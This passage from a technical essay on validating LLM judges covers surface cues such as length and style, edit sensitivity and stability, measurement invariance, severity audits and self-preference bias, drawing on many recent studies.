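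That leaves two explanations. The judge's ratings may have reflected a different sense of "useful" from the experts', or they may have been affected by something irrelevant in the human drafts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge rated model-like fluency as quality, which is plausible, but they did not test it directly. They could have had a model rewrite the human drafts without changing the content, as Balog and colleagues did with passages. If the human drafts' ratings then rose sharply, fluency would be the likely explanation.

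The correlation between Qwen3-235B's judgments and the experts' rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the prompt included similar comparisons, the experts' verdicts on them, and research gaps taken from human drafts. This suggests the model could apply something closer to the experts' standard after seeing examples. But human drafts won most of their matches, so the examples may also have taught the model to favour drafts that look human.

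### Passing against an outdated model

A wrong assumption can also make a bad judge pass. GPT-4o won or tied 13.7% of its GDPval comparisons, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 performance nears human experts across key industries*. A program that always chose the human's work without reading it would have agreed with the expert graders in about 86% of GPT-4o's comparisons, but in only about 15% of GPT-5.5's.

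Older models also made mistakes that were easy to spot. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini and Grok often promised files they did not provide, and that more than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A better prompt eliminated them. A judge could do well on such work by noticing missing files and broken formatting, but that would be weak evidence that it could find a wrong assumption in a tidy financial model.

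Suppose there are two versions of the invented judge of research summaries, and both give the experts an average of 7.5 and the older model 5.5, so that both have a d of 2. One responds to accuracy, while the other marks down the typical style of a model. A new model then writes summaries that are slightly more accurate than the experts' but still in that style. The first judge gives the new model an average of 8, so its d falls to −0.5 and its AUC to about 0.36. The second gives it 5.5, the same as the older model, so its d stays at 2.

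If a team reran the test with the new model and still assumed the experts were better, it would reject the accurate judge and keep the one that penalises style.

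## Surface cues that separate experts from models

A judge can pass a known-groups test just by penalising a model's typical style, because a text's provenance (who or what produced it) determines its label and also affects how it looks. Suppose 90% of the older model's summaries of research papers contain bullet points, compared with 20% of the experts'. A judge that ignores accuracy and scores only on this surface cue, giving 5 to summaries with bullet points and 7 to the rest, would give the experts an average of 6.6 and the model 5.2. Its d would be about 2, the same as for the invented judge in earlier sections, and its AUC would be 0.85.

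### How much surface form gives away

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well surface cues predict the labels in public datasets used to validate judges. They worried most about labels based on how a text was produced rather than on a reading by someone who didn't know its source. Such labels can be correct for every text and still be useless for validation, because a judge can reproduce them without assessing quality.

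They propose a measure called validation power:

validation power = human agreement with the labels − agreement of the best surface-only predictor

The surface-only predictors are three simple statistical models. One uses only a text's length, another uses ten counts and rates (of digits, punctuation and hedging words, for example), and the last uses short strings of characters. Suppose human readers agree with 80% of a dataset's labels and the best predictor agrees with 78%. Validation power, the gap between the two, is then 2 points, and a judge that agrees with 79% of the labels may be relying only on style. If the best predictor agreed with only 55%, validation power would be 25 points, and the judge's 79% would be much better evidence that it relies on more than style.

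How well a surface cue separates experts from models can differ between pairs and single texts. If the expert's summary of each paper is always slightly shorter than the model's, but summaries range from 100 words for short papers to 600 for long ones, the length of a single summary is almost no help in identifying who wrote it. Given both summaries of the same paper, however, picking the shorter one always identifies the expert's. Conversely, a cue that separates good texts from bad ones across a whole dataset is no help within a pair if both texts have it. Researchers therefore have to measure validation power in the format the judge will use.

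The table shows how well the best surface-only predictor did. Chance-corrected agreement is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match, and guessing would get 50% of pairs right.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Single texts, chance-corrected | Pairs, chance-corrected | Pairs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | Role in the pair | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
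| RewardBench 2 | Role in the pair | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | Role in the pair | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| Corpus labelled purely by provenance | Role in the pair | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

MT-Bench is Zheng and colleagues' set of questions and human votes. In the other datasets, the makers labeled each text as either the preferred or the rejected answer.

Chen and colleagues present the paired results as much more worrying than the single-text ones, but part of that contrast comes from reporting them on different scales. The paired result is an accuracy of 67.4%, while the single-text result is a chance-corrected agreement of 0.30, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 65% when the two labels are equally common. When both are measured by chance-corrected agreement, pairs are easier to predict than single texts in MT-Bench and RewardBench 2, and harder in RewardBench and RM-Bench.

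More importantly, Chen and colleagues did not measure human agreement on these datasets, so they cannot report validation power for any of them. MT-Bench allows a rough estimate because two human graders agreed on 81% of comparisons without ties. If the same ceiling applies to these pairs, validation power would be about 14 points, and surface form alone would cover more than half the distance from chance to human agreement.

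The 99.6% figure comes from a corpus that some of the same researchers built earlier, in which nearly all the preferred texts fall within a narrow range of lengths. It shows how bad the problem can get but doesn't measure how common it is. The public datasets are far less extreme.

The MT-Bench result also counts against the theory. Labels from human votes should be harder to predict from surface form than labels from a text's role, but they were the easiest to predict of the public labels. Chen and colleagues suggest that their account of provenance may be incomplete, or that people's preferences about open-ended answers may be largely about length, and say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

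Other work has found the same problem in human labels. *Style over Substance* (2026) examined a dataset in which people chose between descriptions of the emotions in a video. A predictor given only the identity of the model that wrote each description matched 65.5% of the choices. The content score from a text-based reward model designed to separate content from style matched only 50.5%, which is chance level. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that style alone does not reliably recover the labels in its benchmark, and that reward models' preferences persisted after paraphrasing. Researchers can evidently build datasets without strong surface cues, but they need to check for those cues.

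### RewardBench and RM-Bench

RewardBench tried to stop judges from succeeding simply by favouring long answers. According to Chen and colleagues, it required preferred answers to be no longer than rejected ones. That rule evidently did not hold for every pair, since the preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of the released pairs. A judge that always picks the shorter answer is right in the other 59.7%, which is above chance, so the control reversed the length cue instead of removing it.

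Surface cues can vary between subsets of the same benchmark. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a tool for finding such cues automatically, analysed the six subsets of RewardBench 2 separately. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten strongest predictors of the label were structural features such as length and formatting rather than words. In Precise IF, none of the 95 candidate features significantly predicted the label, although the subset might contain cues that the tool cannot express. A single length rule for the whole benchmark would be too crude for either subset.

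RM-Bench instead presents each correct answer and each incorrect answer in three styles, from plain to elaborate, which allows nine comparisons. In three "easy" comparisons the correct answer is more elaborate, in three "normal" ones the styles match, and in three "hard" ones the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A judge that always picked the more elaborate answer would get every easy comparison right and every hard one wrong. If it guessed on the normal ones, it would score 50% overall, the same as chance. This design probably explains why the surface-only predictors did worst on RM-Bench.

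The three scores also show how strongly a judge depends on style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that one reward model, a judge trained to give numerical scores, was right on 87.6% of easy comparisons, 70.0% of normal ones and 42.0% of hard ones. The average, about 67%, would have hidden that the model did worse than chance on hard comparisons, where the wrong answer looked better. After retraining with a correction based only on length, the scores were 46.3%, 66.7% and 72.0%. The model's preference had switched from elaborate answers to plain ones, much as RewardBench's length rule had reversed a cue.

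### Editing a text to see what moves the verdict

Surface-only predictors show how well a judge could do using surface form alone, but not what any particular judge responds to. GPT-4's 85% agreement with human graders on MT-Bench is well above what these predictors achieved. A more direct way to test what a judge responds to is to change one thing in a text and see whether the verdict changes.

Chen and colleagues did this with sentences from scientific writing. Their construct was whether a claim goes further than its evidence. In an invented example, the evidence supports exactly the claim "The drug may lower blood pressure in older women". Replacing "older women" with "adults" widens the claim's scope, and replacing "may lower" with "lowers" makes the claim stronger without changing its scope. Both edits should change a judge's verdict, but moving "in older women" to the start of the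 sentence should not.

Edit sensitivity is how often the verdict changes when an edit should change it, and edit stability is how often the verdict stays the same when it should. Both measures require deciding which edits should change the verdict, and Chen and colleagues left that decision to people. One family of models wrote the edits, a second checked them for unwanted changes, and the judges came from a third. Three annotators then labelled all 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence had been edited. On average, two annotators agreed on 85% of pairs. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the claim and 96 of the 190 meant to leave it alone.

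Using people mattered because the checking model detected that the claim had become broader or stronger in only 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits. An earlier version of the procedure required that model's agreement and rejected all 12 strength edits that had passed the other checks. That requirement would have limited the experiment to changes a model could already detect.

Each judge gave grades, and the researchers chose a cut-off for turning them into verdicts that kept stability at 0.90 or higher.

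| Judge | Edit stability | Edit sensitivity | Sensitivity to wider scope | Sensitivity to greater strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
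| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |
| Mean | 0.945 | 0.319 | 0.383 | 0.262 |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of the edits that introduced overclaiming and 5.5% of the edits that did not matter. Even the best judge missed 44% of the overclaims. The judges missed the removal of a hedge most often, with a sensitivity of 0.210. This weakness matters when judging research summaries, because a summary that drops "may" still reads well and contains no word that looks wrong.

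Stability and sensitivity can take any combination of values from 0 to 1, because they are measured on separate sets of edits. Evidence that a judge ignores formatting and word order therefore does not show whether it notices an exaggerated claim. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has a stability of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Averaging the two numbers would not help, since both of these useless judges would get 0.5.

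High sensitivity can also mislead in practice. *C2-Faith* (2026) tested three judges on chains of reasoning with planted errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most errors, but it also reported errors in 29.6% of the unaltered chains. o4-mini was the better judge once false alarms were taken into account.

The stability figure of 0.945 does not show that the judges ignore length, the best-known surface cue. The researchers tried five kinds of edit meant to be harmless but dropped the two that made sentences longer, because the annotators could not agree on whether those were harmless. Some of the added phrases, such as "as is well known", made new claims. Even after the researchers filtered these out, one annotator still thought that a more precise description changed what the sentence said.

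Earlier work had already tested sensitivity in judges, although Chen and colleagues believed that nobody had measured it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a testing tool published five months before their paper, included both edits meant to change the correct label and edits meant to preserve it. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) tested whether automatic reviewers lowered their scores after someone damaged a paper's logic. Chen and colleagues' more distinctive contribution is to have people decide the direction of each edit and to report sensitivity only alongside stability.

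Some of the work the paper announces has also not been done. Its abstract states that telling a model to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite directions, which would explain an earlier finding that such instructions make models overgeneralise more. The body lists that experiment as not yet run, along with a test of whether combining several judges improves stability without improving sensitivity, and an estimate of how much provenance-based labels inflate a judge's apparent accuracy.

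### Newer and stronger judges

The experiment covered only one construct. Its seven judges were also mostly small or cheap models, and a frontier model might do much better. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the strongest judges of late 2026 with people setting the direction of the edits, but several studies have tested newer models in other ways.

A judge can be right about nearly every ordinary answer and still miss many deliberate flaws. *MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) used harmless and harmful edits to test three judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna. On school maths problems, GPT-5.6 Luna judged 96% to 97% of the original answers correctly and changed its verdict after fewer than 1% of harmless edits. It caught only 41% of the edits that made a correct answer worse when one model wrote them, and 55% when another did. On MT-Bench conversations it caught 63%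 to 65%. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, judged about 90% of the maths answers correctly but caught only about 10% of the harmful edits. More accurate judges generally caught more harmful edits.

These figures are not directly comparable with Chen and colleagues', because models both wrote and checked the edits. Changing which model wrote the edits shifted detection of harmful edits by an average of 7.5 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points for reactions to harmless edits. A single sensitivity figure therefore depends partly on the edits used to measure it.

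A contest system can test whether a computer program works, so researchers don't have to decide who is right. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) put single defects into programs that a contest had accepted, and compared how judges reacted to these defects and to edits that left the program's behaviour unchanged. Their Claude and Gemini judges were statistically indistinguishable at predicting which submissions the contest would accept, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.77. Claude was clearly better at detecting the defects, with an AUC of 0.84 against Gemini's 0.75. Someone who chose between them by how well they predicted acceptance would, if anything, have picked Gemini, which was worse at detecting defects.

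*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) included stronger models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 5 Sonnet. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how similar two documents were in meaning when one sentence differed. When the middle sentence of a 19-sentence document was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave near-perfect scores. Those scores may be fair, since the other 18 sentences were identical, but a judge that weighed errors this way would barely mark down a research summary that reversed the study's main result.

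Judges do better on some kinds of error. In *C2-Faith*, each of the three judges caught a large share of the planted errors, and few errors escaped all three. Those that did were usually changes of wording that, like a missing hedge, still sounded plausible and contradicted no formula or symbol.

Judges can also fail to change their verdict when the text stays the same but the criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria from HealthBench, so that a response which had met a criterion should now fail it. The verdict flipped in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, but probably not most. In many of the cases where the verdict did not flip, the judge was probably reacting more to the general look of the response than to the criterion.

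### A legal exam with marks for style and substance

Most studies assess one quality at a time, but Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had marks for several. They entered three models in the exam for membership of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, each model drafted a legal judgment. The official examining committee marked the drafts out of 90 for substance and out of 10 for style and language. GPT-4o then marked them using the same criteria, with a correct legal analysis as a reference.

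| Draft written by | Substance, committee | Substance, GPT-4o | Style, committee | Style, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30 | 80 | 7 | 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 23 | 82 | 7 | 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 5 | 77 | 3 | 8 |

GPT-4o's style scores were within a point of the committee's for two of the three drafts, but its substance scores were at least 50 points too high for all three. The widest disagreement was over the use of legal provisions, where the committee gave each draft 0 out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each 28. The drafts cited irrelevant and nonexistent provisions. They also looked convincing, and Karp and colleagues report that even the committee was fooled at first glance.

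The marks don't quite show that GPT-4o could judge style but not substance, or that good style misled it. GPT-4o gave every draft 8 points for style, including Bielik's, which the committee thought was worth 3, and between 86% and 91% of the marks for substance. A judge that was generous to everything would produce the same pattern, and would agree with the committee about style whenever a draft happened to deserve a high mark. Nobody tested whether rewriting a draft in clumsy prose lowered its marks for substance. The study covers only three drafts and one judge that was already old in 2025, so it is best treated as a clear example of a judge missing serious faults in fluent text, for reasons not yet established.

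### When a surface cue is part of quality

A defender of judges could reply that surface cues are often part of quality. Thorough answers tend to be longer, clear formatting helps readers, and a careful summary needs words like "may". If the experts' summaries are better partly because they are concise, a judge should reward concision.

For some criteria, surface features should clearly affect the score. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that formatting should not affect a score for faithfulness to a source but may well affect a score for professionalism. Adding relevant detail should lower a summary's score for concision and could raise its score for coverage. The *MAWILE* software's planned test on MT-Bench similarly excluded length changes from the harmless edits because the rubric rewarded depth. Even Chen and colleagues' surface-only predictors count hedging words, which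 are part of the construct when the question is whether a claim is overstated. A predictor's success therefore does not prove that a dataset's labels are bad.

Ludwick and Hsiao also found that edits test judges better when they are designed for the criterion being judged. They ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness by how often each reacted correctly to edits designed for that criterion. The ranking correlated at 0.85 with how well the same models separated faithful from unfaithful summaries in a human-labelled benchmark. With a fixed set of general-purpose edits, the correlation was 0.10.

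The reply still needs a separate defense for each cue and criterion. A known-groups test cannot show whether a cue is part of quality or merely accompanies it, but changing the cue and having experts judge the result can. For example, researchers could trim a summary without removing information and ask blinded experts whether it had improved. If the experts say it has, concision is part of what they value, and the judge's score should rise too. If they see no difference but the judge's score rises, the judge is relying on a correlation between concision and quality.

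A judge can give too much weight even to a legitimate cue. Style was worth 10 of the 100 points on the Polish exam, and even excellent style should not have made up for citing laws that do not exist. A judge of research summaries that gave most of the weight to concision could still separate experts from a long-winded older model, but training a model on its scores would reward brevity more than accuracy.

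## Whether a score means the same for every producer

Suppose an expert and a model write equally good summaries of the same research paper, but the judge scores the expert's higher because it gives concision too much weight. The same score then stands for different levels of quality depending on who wrote the summary, which violates what measurement specialists call measurement invariance.

### Slopes and intercepts

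Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss invariance because researchers have been giving language models personality tests designed for people. They use a definition from Meredith (1993), which in the case of a judge comes to this:

F(score | quality, group) = F(score | quality)

A score means the same for every producer only if, at any given level of quality, texts by experts and texts by models have the same distribution of scores. The two groups can still have different average scores, as long as the difference comes entirely from quality.

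A simple model shows what this requires:

score = intercept + slope × quality + error

The slope is the number of points that one extra unit of quality adds to the score, and the intercept is the score when quality is zero. Each group of producers can have its own slope and intercept.

If the slopes are equal, an improvement of a given size adds the same number of points whoever made it. A researcher could then say that a new version of a model had improved as much as a group of experts had after training. To say whether the model's work is as good as the experts', the researcher would have to compare the groups' average scores, which also requires equal intercepts. Meredith's full definition requires the errors to have the same distribution too. If the judge's scores were noisier for models, for example, more of the models' good summaries would fall below a cut-off.

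When the slopes are equal and the errors average zero, the gap between the groups has two parts:

score gap = difference in intercepts + slope × difference in quality

The difference in intercepts is an offset, the amount by which the judge over- or under-scores one producer's work relative to another's when their true quality is equal. In the table, the slope is 1 and the scores come from the invented judge of research summaries.

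| Case | True quality, experts | True quality, model | Offset, experts | Offset, model | Average score, experts | Average score, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Offsets create the gap | 6.5 | 6.5 | +1 | −1 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Offset hides part of the gap | 8.5 | 5.5 | −1 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Offset hides the whole gap | 7.5 | 5.5 | 0 | +2 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

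The first three cases produce the same averages. If the spread within each group is also the same, all three have a d of 2 and an AUC of 0.92.

Unequal slopes distort comparisons between models and experts as the models improve. Suppose the judge's slope is 1 for experts and 0.5 for models, with intercepts of 0 and 2.75. The older model's summaries, with a true quality of 5.5, still average 5.5. A new model that matches the experts at 7.5 would score 6.5 and appear to be a point behind them.

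### Why the gap cannot establish invariance

A team that runs the known-groups test observes the two-point score gap, but not the difference in intercepts or the difference in quality. To read the gap as a difference in quality, the team has to assume that the intercepts are equal, which is part of invariance. Using the test as evidence of invariance would therefore be circular.

Even if the team already knows that the experts are better, it does not know the slope. A judge with a slope of zero, whose scores do not respond to quality, would produce the same gap if it had an offset of two points in the experts' favour.

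Ranking texts well within one group also does not show that a judge's scores mean the same thing across groups. In *LitReview Arena*, the Qwen3-235B judge agreed with experts about the AI systems but not about the human drafts, a pattern Zhao and colleagues describe as a bias of AI towards AI. The judge may track quality among AI systems and still have a much lower intercept for human drafts.

Psychologists usually test invariance by comparing the slopes and intercepts of many questions across groups. Researchers could try this with a rubric, treating each criterion as a question. They might find that a judge marks models down on concision alone. But if the judge gave models an extra point on every criterion, the extra points would count as higher quality in the analysis.

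Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a related model to separate a text's quality from a judge's use of the scale. Their judges graded the same texts with an original prompt and with versions that had typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Because the texts stayed the same, the researchers could attribute changes in the scores to the prompts. The effect of the producer is harder to isolate because each text has only one producer. Having a model rewrite an expert's summary comes close to changing only the producer, if the rewriting does not change the summary's quality.

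### An audit of severity

A judge can also score everyone's work too high or too low, a tendency that measurement specialists call severity. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it in 12 judges using 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam. The other 1,400 were English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters scored each essay. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses in writing before collecting the data. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English essays.

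On ENEM's 1,000-point scale, the judges' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding the same number to all of a judge's scores leaves the correlation unchanged, so correlation does not measure severity. The table shows six of the judges, with negative numbers for those that scored lower than people did.

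| Judge | Severity on ENEM, % of scale | Severity on ASAP, % of scale | Correlation on ENEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +3.0 | −19.1 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −2.3 | −11.6 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.6 | −21.7 | 0.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −13.7 | −31.4 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.7 | −17.8 | 0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −18.9 | −18.4 | 0.53 |

The human scores for ENEM came from websites that correct practice essays, so the zero point is uncertain, but the spread between judges does not depend on it. On the four sets of ASAP essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two human raters' averages differed by about 1%. Eleven judges will naturally spread more widely than two people, but even after allowing for that, Sunkavalli found that severity varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as among the human raters.

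Severity also changed between versions of a judge. The average ENEM score fell by 133 points from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 and rose by 125 from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite. The smallest of the five differences between versions, 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, was still more than chance would explain. The judges ran on a hosted service, so changes to the service's software could have contributed.

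In an exploratory analysis, Sunkavalli found that the severity of 5 of the 11 judges differed between the two collections by more than the general shift. The collections differed in language, rubric and student population, but the rubric alone could have a large effect. When judges gave the same ENEM essays one overall mark instead of five separate ones, their severity changed by between −0.79 and +0.41 standard deviations of the human scores. A team therefore cannot assume that a judge's severity on one task will be the same on another.

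The slopes varied too. On ENEM, judges scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points above the human scores on average, and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because a very low human score is often partly due to bad luck in the marking. Sunkavalli checked for the artefact on ASAP by grouping essays by one rater's scores and comparing the judges with the other rater. The judges still compressed the scale on two sets of essays, but they didn't on a third, and they stretched it on the fourth.

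### Predictions that failed

Several of the audit's predictions failed, including Sunkavalli's expectation that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with people. The correction swapped 16 pairs of judges in the ranking, but the largest swap involved a difference in agreement of only 0.029. Chance alone could produce differences of up to 0.107, so the test could not have detected a smaller effect. Still, the result does not support the idea that severity misleads people who choose judges by agreement.

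Another prediction was that a version update would change severity without changing agreement, so anyone monitoring only agreement would miss it. None of the five version changes fitted this pattern, and agreement clearly moved in four of them. Checking agreement would have given some warning, but it would not have shown whether scores had gone up or down, or by how much. Comparing average scores on 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes. Detecting the fifth, a 19-point change, took about 100 essays.

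Sunkavalli also predicted that averaging three scores would make the best judge about as accurate as a second trained human. Most judges were consistent enough to reach the usual standard of reliability with only one score per essay. But the best judge's error was smaller than the typical disagreement between two human raters on only one of the four ASAP sets.

The last failure concerned halo, the tendency for an overall impression to influence marks for separate qualities. The planned comparison narrowly suggested that judges showed more halo than trained raters, but it used different essays and rubrics for each group. When Sunkavalli compared judges and human raters on the same essays and rubric, no judge showed more halo than the more susceptible of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, partly because the second comparison was not planned in advance.

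### What anchoring repairs

The audit also tested a repair called anchoring, in an analysis added after the original plan. Anchoring compares a judge's scores with human scores on a small set of essays, then subtracts the average difference from all the judge's scores. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite failed essays with passing human scores in 56% of all cases before anchoring and 10% after anchoring on 100 essays. False passes rose from 1% to 16%, so Nova Lite still put 26% of essays on the wrong side of the pass mark.

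Across all the judges, anchoring reduced the typical error from 191 points to 160. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting an average cannot remove. Some of it presumably came from errors in the human scores.

A judge that is equally severe with every producer does not change their ranking, unless scores hit the top or bottom of the scale. Suppose two systems have true quality of 7.0 and 7.1. A judge that takes a point off everything gives them 6.0 and 6.1 on average, so the better system stays ahead. A judge that adds 0.3 only to the weaker system's scores gives them 7.3 and 7.1 on average, which reverses the order.

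If different judges score different producers, a difference in the judges' severity can shift one producer's scores relative to another's. If a team scored last year's models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and this year's with Sonnet 4.6, this year's models would start 133 points behind on the ENEM scale. Sunkavalli found that anchoring each judge version separately removed almost all of this false decline.

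Anchoring on student essays would not correct an offset between people and models, because it adjusts everyone's scores in the same way. To correct it, a team would need human scores for texts from each producer. Offsets can also arise between groups of people. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, Huang and Wilson (2025) found that scores from language models and from a traditional scoring system both differed from human scores for students learning English. The overall gaps were larger for the traditional system.

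### Offsets between people and models

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared a language model judge with human readers on 100 human-written stories from an online writing forum and another 100 written by five recent models. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, and a group of 115 readers rated the stories from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without being told who had written them.

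On novelty, the readers gave the human stories an average of 3.03 and the models' stories 3.18, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judge's averages were 4.20 and 4.90. If we take the readers' ratings as the measure of quality, the judge overrated the models' stories by about 0.55 points relative to the human ones. Its gap was wider than the readers' on nine of the 11 qualities.

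Tutone and colleagues conclude that the judge was strongly biased towards the models, but the evidence is weaker for some qualities. On overall creativity, the judge's gap was 0.10 points and the readers' was 0.11. The judge's gap was statistically significant only because its scores hardly varied. It gave every model story a perfect 5 for creativity, so it could not have shown a larger preference or distinguished between those stories.

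The readers' ratings are also an imperfect standard. Each story had only about two ratings, and people and models wrote from different prompts. Most readers were native Italian speakers, and anyone who chose the Italian version of a human story read a translation by Gemini 3 Pro. The translation may have made the human stories seem more like the models'.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) reports that language model judges scored feedback they had generated themselves higher than experts did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. Severity alone could not cause this, because it would move both scores in the same direction. The pattern could arise if the judges' scores rose more steeply with quality than the experts' did and the models' feedback really was better.

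### Self-preference

A judge that overrates its own writing has an offset for one producer, itself. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) credits Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) with showing that this bias is distinct and measurable. They had models evaluate news summaries and found that models that were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more.

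One measure of self-preference is the difference between a judge's scores for its own summaries and its scores for other models' summaries. This measure has the same flaw as the known-groups test, because it combines any bias the judge has for or against its own summaries with any real difference in quality. A strong model may rate its own summaries highest because they are the best.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to separate self-preference from real differences in quality. Trained annotators rated 5,364 responses from nine models. The researchers then estimated how far each judge's scores departed from those ratings, letting severity and slope vary by judge. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own responses too high, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The offsets were small, but comparable to the 0.02-point difference between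 GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, if a judge scores long answers higher than people do, that length bias can be counted as self-preference.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 35.5%, 0.3 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave its own wrong answers 65.4%, which was 23.3 points more than it gave other models'. Across all the experiments, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported.

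When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for another model's. This casts doubt on the 2024 result but is not conclusive, because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior and each comparison used between 59 and 173 examples.

Newer judges can also appear to favour themselves because their work is good. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between its scores for its own selections and its scores for other models' selections, but nearly every other judge also scored Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers controlled for quality and left out two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad, no self-preference remained.

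There is better evidence that judges prefer their own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families compare responses from the same families, but no model judged its own responses. The simple difference between how each judge treated its own family and the others mostly reflected how good the families were. It made Qwen judges look strongly biased, with a gap of 16 points, and Yi judges look unbiased.

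Awuni and colleagues instead compared how different judges treated the same family's responses. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from Qwen judges and 54.4% from judges from other families. Yi's responses, which were weaker, received 49.7% from Yi judges and 42.1% from the others. Both families got a lift of 7.6 points from their own judges, and the lifts across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for blinded human judgments did not reduce the effect. The models were fairly old, but *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) describes a clinical study that used physicians' judgments as the reference and found family lifts of 6.6 points for GPT judges and 11.5 points for Gemma judges.

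None of these comparisons would detect an offset that all judges share in favour of model-written text, because it would affect every judge or every response equally. Żatuchin looked for both this shared offset and a model's preference for its own text in Laurito and colleagues' data on five models' choices between human-written and model-written descriptions. A model was only 1.9 percentage points more likely to choose a description if it had written it, which could be chance, though the study could not rule out an effect of up to about 4 points. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

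The shared preference was much larger. All five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. If the invented judge had a similar preference, its two-point gap would understate the experts' lead. Using a judge from a different company than the model it grades would help reduce self-preference, but not this shared preference.

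## From a wide gap to close competitors

An offset of a few tenths of a point hardly matters when the experts score two points above the older model, but it can change which of two new models scores higher when they differ by a tenth of a point. We can use the invented judge of research summaries to work out how much a known-groups test reveals about such close competitors.

### One pair of summaries at a time

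In the invented example, the experts lead the older model by 2 points, and the standard deviation (SD) within each group is 1. To see what happens when the gap shrinks, suppose that each producer has one true level of quality and that the rest of the spread is the judge's error, which follows a bell curve. The calculation behind the AUC then gives the chance that the better producer's summary gets the higher score:

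chance of a correct pair = Φ(gap / (√2 × error SD))

A judge with an error SD of 1 orders two models 2 points apart correctly 92% of the time, as before. For two new models 0.1 points apart, the same judge is right with probability Φ(0.07), or about 53%, little better than a coin toss. To order the close pair correctly 92% of the time, it would need an error SD of 0.05.

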